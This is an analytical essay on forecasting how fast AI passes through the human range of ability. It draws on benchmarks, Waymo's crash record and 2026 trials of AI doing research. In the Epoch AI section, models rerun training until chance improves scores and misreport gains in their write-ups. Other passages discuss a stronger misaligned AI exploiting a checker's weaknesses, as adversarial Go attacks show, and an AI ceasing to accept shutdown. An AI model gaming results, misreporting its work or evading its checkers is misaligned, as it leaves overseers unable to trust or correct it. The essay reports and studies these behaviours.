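METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast language models are improving. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. They average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how their chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The AI usually works several times faster than a person.

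*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours among public models in November 2026, on newer and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At the old pace, the longest horizon would have grown from one hour to only about seven in those 20 months.

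The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio production. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article on the July results, puts the median project at 11.5 hours of professional work. Human reviewers compare the AI's files with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 met it on 16.1% in July 2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

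ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an AI can learn something unfamiliar. It puts the AI into abstract, game-like environments without instructions, so the AI has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. People can solve all the environments. The leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

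ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests models on predicting the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. It compares models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. It grades them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In 2024 the best models did about as well as the public. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that the best models had passed the public but still trailed the superforecasters. GPT-4.5, the best model, scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081.

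| Test | Human baseline | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Skilled professionals new to the task | About 1 hour, March 2025 | Up to 27 hours, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A professional's finished project | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | People, who can solve every environment | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3% and 79%, November 2026 |
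| ForecastBench | The public and superforecasters | About level with the public, 2024 | Between the public and superforecasters, October 2025 |

Of the four, only ForecastBench compares AI with both ordinary people and experts, so only it can give something like a crossing time. The institute extended the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models would then have taken about two years to go from the level of the public to that of the best forecasters, not counting the part of the human range below the public.

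The other tests show AI approaching a human standard, but their percentages can make its progress look more sudden than it is. When a project either passes or fails, steady improvement raises the pass rate slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the end. The odds of passing are less misleading, and on the Remote Labor Index they rose by about 25% a month from October 2025 to July 2026, and by about 38% a month from then until November. Progress did speed up, but much less than the jump in the pass rate from 16% to 41% suggests.

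Some of the rise also comes from better setups around the models. In the July tests, a second agent critically inspected each delivery and sent it back for changes, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. On ARC-AGI-3, the same OpenAI model scored 30 points higher with a different setup. These gains are real, because a company that wants AI to do research would use the best setup available. But they can come all at once, without any change in the underlying model.

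### From a day's work to a year's

An AI with an 8-hour horizon can do about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a working day, and 2,000 hours is about a working year. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(2,000 / 8) ≈ 8 doublings

The time this takes depends heavily on the doubling time. The last row of the table shows a case in which the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

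| Time per doubling | From 8 to 2,000 hours | From 27 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 56 months | 43 months |
| 3.6 months | 29 months | 22 months |
| 3.6 months, falling by 10% each time | 21 months | 17 months |

Horizons would reach a working year in about September 2028 at the pace METR measured in November 2026, and in mid-2030 at the older pace.

These dates are not very sensitive to METR's exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more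 skilled people. If it did, they would have finished sooner than an average professional, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true progress would be faster than METR's estimate.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a different set of machine-learning problems and finds that the horizon doubles every 4.8 months. Its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate. It is encouraging that the two sources agree on pace, but they differ enough on length that there is reason not to read much into any single figure.

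Doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since AI has kept doubling its horizon on these longer tasks, comparing recent progress with the older part of the trend may make it look less impressive than it is.

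### Why a horizon is not a rank among people

None of these calculations gives a crossing time, because a horizon doesn't measure how many people an AI is better than. An ordinary software engineer can finish a year-long project, which is far beyond a 27-hour horizon, but an AI with that horizon may still beat the engineer at nearly every hour-long task. The best engineer in the world may also be able to finish a year-long project. The two engineers differ in the quality and speed of their work, and no particular horizon marks the point at which AI passes either of them.

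People also fail at long tasks. If skilled people completed only 40% of the 27-hour tasks, an AI that completed 50% would already be better at them. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore compares AI's success rate with people's instead of with a fixed 50%. The horizon in the title, about 844,000 years, is so large because the figure grows towards infinity as AI gets close to matching people's reliability at tasks of every length. An AI that matches or exceeds that reliability has no finite horizon. The writer accepts that such horizons depend heavily on how good the people are, but using stronger people moved the estimated date at which AI reaches human level only from early to late 2026. This fits the finding by Kinniment and colleagues that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

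METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and an automatic score, and the people METR times know no more about the project than a new employee would. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that take people longer aren't consistently harder for AI, so the idea of a horizon may not apply to much of that work. It does apply in some other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, where METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

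### Six slow years or a fast finish

The record since 2020 is strong evidence against the view that AI passes from useless to superhuman almost at once. GPT-3 could write a passable paragraph in 2020, and GPT-4 beat most people on many exams in 2023. Late in 2026, the best models still can't do everything a good office worker does. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI the regular tasks of the research organization Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still didn't meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. On this evidence, AI has spent at least six years crossing the human range in everyday office work and hasn't finished.

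But most of those years passed before models could do a professional's work, and progress has sped up since. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The figure from November 2026 is about 110 days.

The speed-up could be temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of companies' computing spending. While that share is small, a company can multiply it without spending much more in total, but only once. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026.

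Pretraining, the broad kind of learning that raises many skills together, seems to have sped up as well as reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows that the average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability its models give to the correct next token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the models may not have improved as much at predicting other kinds of text.

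AI may itself be causing some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded, by the same account, that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If it is right and the doubled pace lasts, Greenblatt's estimate of three or four years for AI to go from the level of the median professional to that of the best would shrink to about two.

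In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. Yet the longest horizon in November was 27 hours. METR's switch to harder tasks in the meantime may have held that figure down, but the year's progress was still closer to what Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, expected in January than to what she feared in March.

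Both readings are therefore right about different parts of the human range. Language models took years to get from a beginner's level to a professional's in most office work, so the pessimists are wrong to expect a very short passage there. On software tasks that a program can score, AI took about 20 months to go from failing half of the one-hour tasks to usually matching or beating skilled people. Go programs took roughly as long to get from the level of the weakest professional to that of the best player. The six slow years are weak evidence that AI will stay near the level of good researchers for long, because AI spent few of those years near that level.

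### Byrnes's different kind of AI

The researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom and Doom 1* that none of this progress shows how fast AI will cross the human range, because he expects a different kind of AI to cross it. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, however much training or software people add to them. In his view, somebody will eventually discover a far more powerful way of learning, and an AI that uses it will go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly.

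Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet the same unmodified design let people learn farming, science and rocketry, none of which evolution prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core which language models lack, and that companies have made up for its absence with huge amounts of computing and engineering. If he is right, people who extrapolate from language models are measuring how fast a clumsy substitute for that core improves.

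In 2025 he gave some rough figures:

- The new AI would learn on something like a single gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the computing that language models needed in 2022.
- People would need between 0 and 30 person-years of work to take it from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence.
- It would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes says the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years of research for the second step. On his own figures, 30 researchers would need at most a year, and 300 could in principle do it in about five weeks. Many people could attempt it, because nobody would need a large data centre. Alignment bootstrapping would also become much harder. People might have years with language models near human level, but they would have to use them to align a kind of AI that didn't exist yet and that Byrnes expects to be far more prone to deception.

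The brain shows that learning can be much more efficient than in today's models, but not that the first AI to learn in a similar way would work well. The first working version of a new method is usually poor, whereas evolution had hundreds of millions of years to tune the brain. Even so, a person needs about two decades of learning, helped by what earlier generations wrote down, before doing useful research. The argument for a sudden crossing also depends on Byrnes's range of 0 to 30 person-years, which he openly presents as a guess.

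Byrnes compared the undiscovered method to a single example, the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote. He doubted that companies would necessarily have solved it by spending billions, and pointed out that a proof might turn out to be elegant. The first computer-verified proof was enormous and came from work with a heavily funded language model, though a short proof may still exist.

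Byrnes expects language models to be useful tools in the search for the new kind of AI, much like existing research software, rather than to find it themselves. If the models did find it, they would already be doing research at a high level, so a near-human period of some length would have come first. Byrnes considered this possibility but wasn't sure it mattered to him, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery.

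Slow progress in language models can't count against his view, since he expects it. A language model that became superintelligent would refute him, but he also set an easier test that could be met sooner. He doesn't think a language model will ever write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is only weak evidence that he is wrong, because a client has already decided what each of its projects should achieve. His estimate of the work needed can be tested only once somebody builds a promising AI of the new kind. If that AI were still mediocre after several hundred person-years of further work, the crossing would not be the sudden one he expects.

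## Whether rare failures keep AI near human performance for years

AI might also stay near human level because of rare failures, even if its average performance rises quickly. A system that does as well as people in ordinary situations can still go wrong in unusual ones. Most of a good system's remaining failures come from the long tail, a large number of situations that are each rare. If developers have to fix these one at a time, each fix achieves less than the one before. Suppose there are a million kinds of difficult situation, and the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Handling the ten most common would prevent 20% of failures, the thousand most common 52%, and the 100,000 most common still only 84%.

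If AI research works like this, then for years AI will do most of the job but still need people for the rest. The argument depends on AI not learning something general that removes thousands of failures at once.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. In 2007, six driverless vehicles completed a course through mock city traffic in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 but didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and about 39 million in 2024.

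Rare failures also take a long time to measure. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million driverless miles. At the human rate in the IIHS study, an average driver would have about four over that distance, but would have two or fewer 23% of the time by luck alone. Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are much rarer. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities have one about every 4.8 million miles. Even driverless cars that never had such a crash would need to drive about 14 million miles before anyone could be 95% confident that they were safer than human drivers.

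Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for the comparison. The table shows crashes per million miles, and the two rates in its first row come from Smart Cities Dive.

| Type of crash | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable to police, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 271 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
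| Serious injury or death, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 271 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Crashes of automated cars and human drivers are hard to compare, mainly because companies have had to report almost every scrape, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 automated-car crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 22% of the crashes and compared the Waymo ones among these with police records and mileage for human drivers in the same cities. In its own comparison, Waymo counts only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, raises the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

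Both comparisons leave out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. The IIHS results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Waymo's cars are clearly safer than the average driver on city streets, but the average is well below the top of the human range, and nobody has compared Waymo's cars with the most careful drivers.

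Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state barred its driverless cars from them. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides and made corrections after similar incidents in May, but regulators still found "recurring incursions" into construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

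Rare failures have delayed Waymo's cars for years, but they haven't kept the cars' driving near human level. The cars have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as people do on city streets, yet they still need remote staff to help them out of some situations, so their ability is uneven even within a single skill. Rare failures mostly postpone when AI can do the whole job, and in the meantime its performance in ordinary cases can far exceed people's.

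### From 50% to 99%

Long software tasks also give an AI many chances to fail. If an AI succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*ⁿ. An AI that gets 99% of steps right completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it could fail at only about one step in 10,000.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this into a model of METR's time horizons. He assumed that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Its 50% horizon *h* is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An AI with a one-day horizon completes half of one-day tasks but only a quarter of two-day tasks. The horizon at any other success rate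 *q* is

*h* × ln(*q*) / ln(0.5)

For 99% reliability this is *h*/69, so an AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours can do only 23-minute tasks with 99% reliability. Closing that gap takes about six doublings of the horizon, or 22 months at the pace METR measured in November 2026. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes another year. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, going from 50% to 99% would have taken about three and a half years. So under this model the long tail adds a delay, but the delay gets shorter when AI progress speeds up.

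### Whether the failure rate is constant

A constant failure rate fitted METR's data for AI reasonably well in 2025. It predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and METR had measured 0.25. It fitted the data for people badly, because they did much better on long tasks than it predicted. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so at a constant failure rate they would have succeeded at 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%.

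In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success at a task of length *t* is

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37, perhaps because they are better at correcting their own mistakes. Ord accepted in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that he had probably been wrong.

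A falling failure rate makes an AI better at very long tasks than Ord's first model implies, but worse at short ones. The difference is large at high reliability, as the table shows for an AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Each waiting time is how long that horizon would take to reach 27 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months.

| Success rate | Horizon at a constant rate | Wait | Horizon if *k* is 0.6 | Wait |
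|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 months | 4.1 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 months | 1.4 minutes | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 34 months | 1.8 seconds | 57 months |

The 1.8-second figure is only a rough estimate. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord points out that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, which would shorten the wait by about 16 months. He calls horizons at this level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

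There is also doubt about whether the failure rate falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the rate is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of 16 hours. An AI would complete 45% of the four-hour tasks and 36% of the eight-hour ones. If every task had the same constant rate, 45% at four hours would mean 20% at eight. The average falls more slowly in the mixture because nearly all the successes at eight hours come from the easier tasks.

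Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, an AI should succeed on two consecutive runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single run of a two-hour task. Zhao found that the five leading models in an older set of METR's data succeeded on both runs more often than that, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. In a newer set, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. Longer tasks might also be harder per minute, which would produce the same result. The constant-rate model therefore doesn't fit METR's tasks as a group, but it could still be roughly true of each task.

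Repeated runs of the same task offer simpler and more direct evidence about the long tail. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and Fithian that a model's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An AI's failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, more like those of a driver who can't handle construction zones than those of one who loses concentration at random.

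### Superhuman Go programs with blind spots

Go programs show how long such weak spots can last in a system that is far better than people on average. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to plan its moves. It was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version stronger than any human.

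The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. Even when KataGo's search made ten million visits for each move, the attacker still won 72% of games. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

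- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won up to 92% of games.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training against steadily improving attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, then won 81% of games.
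- They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the old type was to blame. Ring attacks beat that one too.

People can easily tell a beginner how to avoid the trap, but the programs learned to avoid only the versions they had encountered. Waymo's corrections in May may have failed for a similar reason. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the programs' weakness, because a program that plays only against an equally strong opponent that plays the same way may never explore such positions.

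Go programs still play above human level in ordinary games, where these positions hardly ever occur. The weakness matters when an opponent looks for it. In alignment bootstrapping, a weaker AI may have to check the work of a stronger one. If the stronger one were misaligned, it would have a reason to look for its checker's weaknesses. The Go results suggest that it might find them with little effort, even if the checker was superhuman on average.

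### Why research forgives some failures

A driver has to deal with whatever is on the road within seconds and can't take back a crash, but a researcher can usually try again. If an AI has an independent 5% chance of solving a problem at each attempt, 60 attempts will produce a solution 95% of the time, and the failed attempts use up only computing power. A success rate between 9% and 18% would make a taxi service unusable, but OpenAI's model solved about that share of the 4,000 mathematical problems it attempted, which produced hundreds of new theorems.

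Retrying works only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. With a good check, retrying also stops errors from building up over a long project. An AI that gets 90% of steps right completes 35% of ten-step projects like Coey's. If a perfect check follows each step and the AI gets up to three tries, it completes 99%. Even with unlimited tries, about 90% of projects come out right if the check catches nine mistakes in ten, and 58% if it catches half.

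Where no check exists, people can run the AI several times and take the most common answer. If each run is right 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs is right 94% of the time. But an AI that always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong stays at 80% however many times people ask. The 83% figure suggests that AI is often closer to this case, so repetition will help less than it would if the runs were independent. Using several models may help more, if they get different questions wrong.

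Rare failures are therefore unlikely to hold AI back for long at proving theorems or making programs faster, where a computer checks every attempt. They could hold it back much longer at judging whether a safety argument is sound, since there is no reliable check and several runs may share the same mistake. Deciding whether to trust a powerful new system is even more like driving, because people may not get a second try. This is a problem for bootstrapping, because much of the work of making AI more capable can be scored, so rare failures could delay safety research while other AI research went ahead.

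### Yudkowsky's opposite conclusion

In a 2021 conversation with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky used self-driving cars to argue that almost-complete AI has little effect until it suddenly has a large one. He did see one way to make money from cars that could handle only 99% of road situations, which was to build new, fenced-off cities where all cars were driverless. He thought the economic gains would be large, but he didn't expect anyone to build such cities.

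Waymo found a cheaper way to limit rare failures. It chose particular cities, kept its passengers off freeways for years and had remote staff ready to help. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week, even though its driverless cars had no access to freeways. Its driverless mileage had grown nearly fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, which is fast but still gave regulators time to respond several times. Yudkowsky's description fits much better with the years before 2020, when the cars could already do most of the driving but had hardly any economic effect.

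Restricting AI to suitable tasks is easier in research than in city driving. People can give AI the tasks whose results they can check and do the rest themselves, so an AI that still fails in many rare cases could be useful for years before it could replace a researcher. But Yudkowsky's argument applies again once AI does nearly all the work. An AI that goes from doing 99% of the work to doing 99.9% makes research another ten times as fast, although it has improved at less than 1% of the job.

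## Whether research ability arrives as one capability or many

People can divide research with AI, giving it the tasks it does well and keeping the rest, only if AI gains research skills at different times. If research depends mostly on one general ability, AI will gain most of those skills at once. If it depends on several separate skills, such as writing code, running experiments, judging results and choosing questions, AI could gain them years apart.

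MIRI's writers lean towards the view that research ability is one general capability. Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He thinks many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies these lessons, much as arithmetic underlies all sorts of counting. He calls the moment when the lessons start to carry over to new fields a "sharp left turn".

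### Why the two halves of the argument pull against each other

MIRI expects AI to cross each human range quickly and to enter the ranges at different times. One general ability would explain the quick crossing, but it would also bring the entry dates closer together. Suppose this ability rises by *v* points a year and each human range is *r* points wide. Suppose also that AI enters the range in the hardest research skill when the ability is *g* points higher than it was on entering the easiest. Then

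crossing time = *r*/*v*

spread = *g*/*v*

The overlap condition requires the spread to be less than the crossing time. The speed *v* cancels out, so *g* must be less than *r*. The first two rows of the table use an *r* of five points and a *g* of two.

| Assumption | Crossing time | Spread | Time within every range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability, rising a point a year | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years |
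| One ability, rising a point a month | 5 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| Separate skills, the last starting 6 years after the first | 6 months | 6 years | None |

If one ability drives every research skill, faster progress shortens the period when AI is at human level in all of them, but can't remove it. If the skills are separate, there may be no such period. But in the last row, AI spends five and a half years better than anyone at one research skill and still below a beginner's level at another, and people could use it for the first skill throughout that time.

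Pessimists can reply that both periods will be short. If the human range is as narrow as it is on Yudkowsky's line, AI might cross each range in a month and enter the last one two months after the first. This reply is consistent, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on the speed of the whole process, and the unevenness adds little.

Pessimists can also combine the two assumptions. Companies might train AI in one skill after another for years until somebody supplies a missing general ingredient, and then all the remaining skills would arrive together. This fits Yudkowsky's 2021 description of existing systems as less useful than human civilization because they were less complete and less self-contained. But pessimists who take this view have to accept years of partly useful AI and argue that it won't help with the problems that matter most.

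*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes alignment bootstrapping as depending on small gaps in ability between successive AI agents. If a general ingredient of research ability arrives late, one of those gaps will be very large. Soares expects safety training to fail at that point, because the usefulness of clear thinking pushes an AI's abilities upwards and nothing comparable pushes its goals towards what people want. An AI that had learned to accept being shut down might stop accepting it, and earlier agents would have to prevent this without ever having seen it happen.

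### What humans gained over chimpanzees

The main evidence for a general ingredient is human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago, and the two species still have very similar brains. Few new genes could have spread by natural selection in that time. Selection favoured people who were good at chipping hand axes, carrying water and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could later build nuclear power stations. Soares points out that people were able to land on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

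Yudkowsky concluded in 2021 that a small improvement to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's problems can add a huge number of abilities at once. If evolution found such an improvement without looking for it, AI developers might too. He also argued against Christiano's expectation of useful precursors, since chimpanzees have at least 95% of the relevant brain design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Soares adds that the change shows even in measures such as flying speed, altitude and weight carried, where humans with machines far outperform every other species.

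Christiano's main reply was that evolution, unlike AI developers, hadn't been selecting for usefulness. He thought this was a simpler explanation than supposing intelligence is unlike every other technology. Yudkowsky agreed that progress might look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but called the rest an argument from ignorance. He said we know from evolution that small changes can have very broad effects, and that Christiano had given no specific reason why this wouldn't happen in AI. Both could be right, since such a change may exist and developers may still build many weaker, commercially useful versions before they find the best one.

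Christiano's other reply was that brain size had long been growing. Three million years ago our ancestors had brains of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, only a little larger than a chimpanzee's, and ours average about 1,350. Humans and chimpanzees also differ at some 35 million letters of DNA, though most of those differences probably do nothing. Brains use so much energy that each increase in size must have brought an offsetting benefit, so there were presumably many intermediate stages of intelligence.

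Growth in brain size doesn't explain when people achieved what they did, however. Farming, writing and spaceflight all came in roughly the last 12,000 years, when brains weren't getting any bigger. People had begun to accumulate knowledge from one generation to the next. A language model gets much of that knowledge at the start of its training, so AI may have no future equivalent of the part of human history that looks most like a sudden jump. Soares lists this reply about culture among others, but chooses not to argue against them.

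The comparison with human evolution also supports only part of the pessimists' argument. Humans evolved the ability to learn research skills, but they still had to learn the skills. A physicist needs years of study to become a good biologist, and a brilliant experimenter can have poor judgement about which questions are worth asking. An AI that acquired the human ability to learn might pick up all the skills of research within days, but human evolution is no guide to how long it would take.

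### Two trials of open-ended research

Two trials in 2026 tested how well AI could do a whole research project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data.

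Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for graphics chips and full internet access. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both of which mean rejection.

The agents handled the engineering, however. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

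The agents also started with ideas much like the original authors'. They went wrong in deciding what to do next. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. AI reviewers criticized their drafts, but the agents responded to serious objections by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

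The original authors had spent months on these questions, and nobody gave human researchers the same six days. But a lack of resources can't fully explain the agents' failures, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers, which may have made them harsher. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same failures.

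Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which AI models had to come up with their own ideas and the results were scored numerically. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours, without internet access, to invent a better way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a method humans had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

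On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method also made training much slower, and at equal running time the legitimate part of the gain was only 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up implied one. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. People therefore had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

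This test was hard in one respect, because the models had to match a success that most human projects would also fail to match. The human researchers published their method because it worked, and Epoch AI picked it afterwards.

Epoch AI also tried two newer models that had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when given the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out a research idea well is still a bottleneck, as well as having the idea. The agents in the Kirgis trial, however, had no trouble with the engineering.

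Other attempts suggest that engineering improved first. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reported in January that three of four attempts to produce a paper automatically had failed during implementation or evaluation. By summer, the agents in both Kirgis trials could get past that stage. The comparison is only rough because the systems and questions were different.

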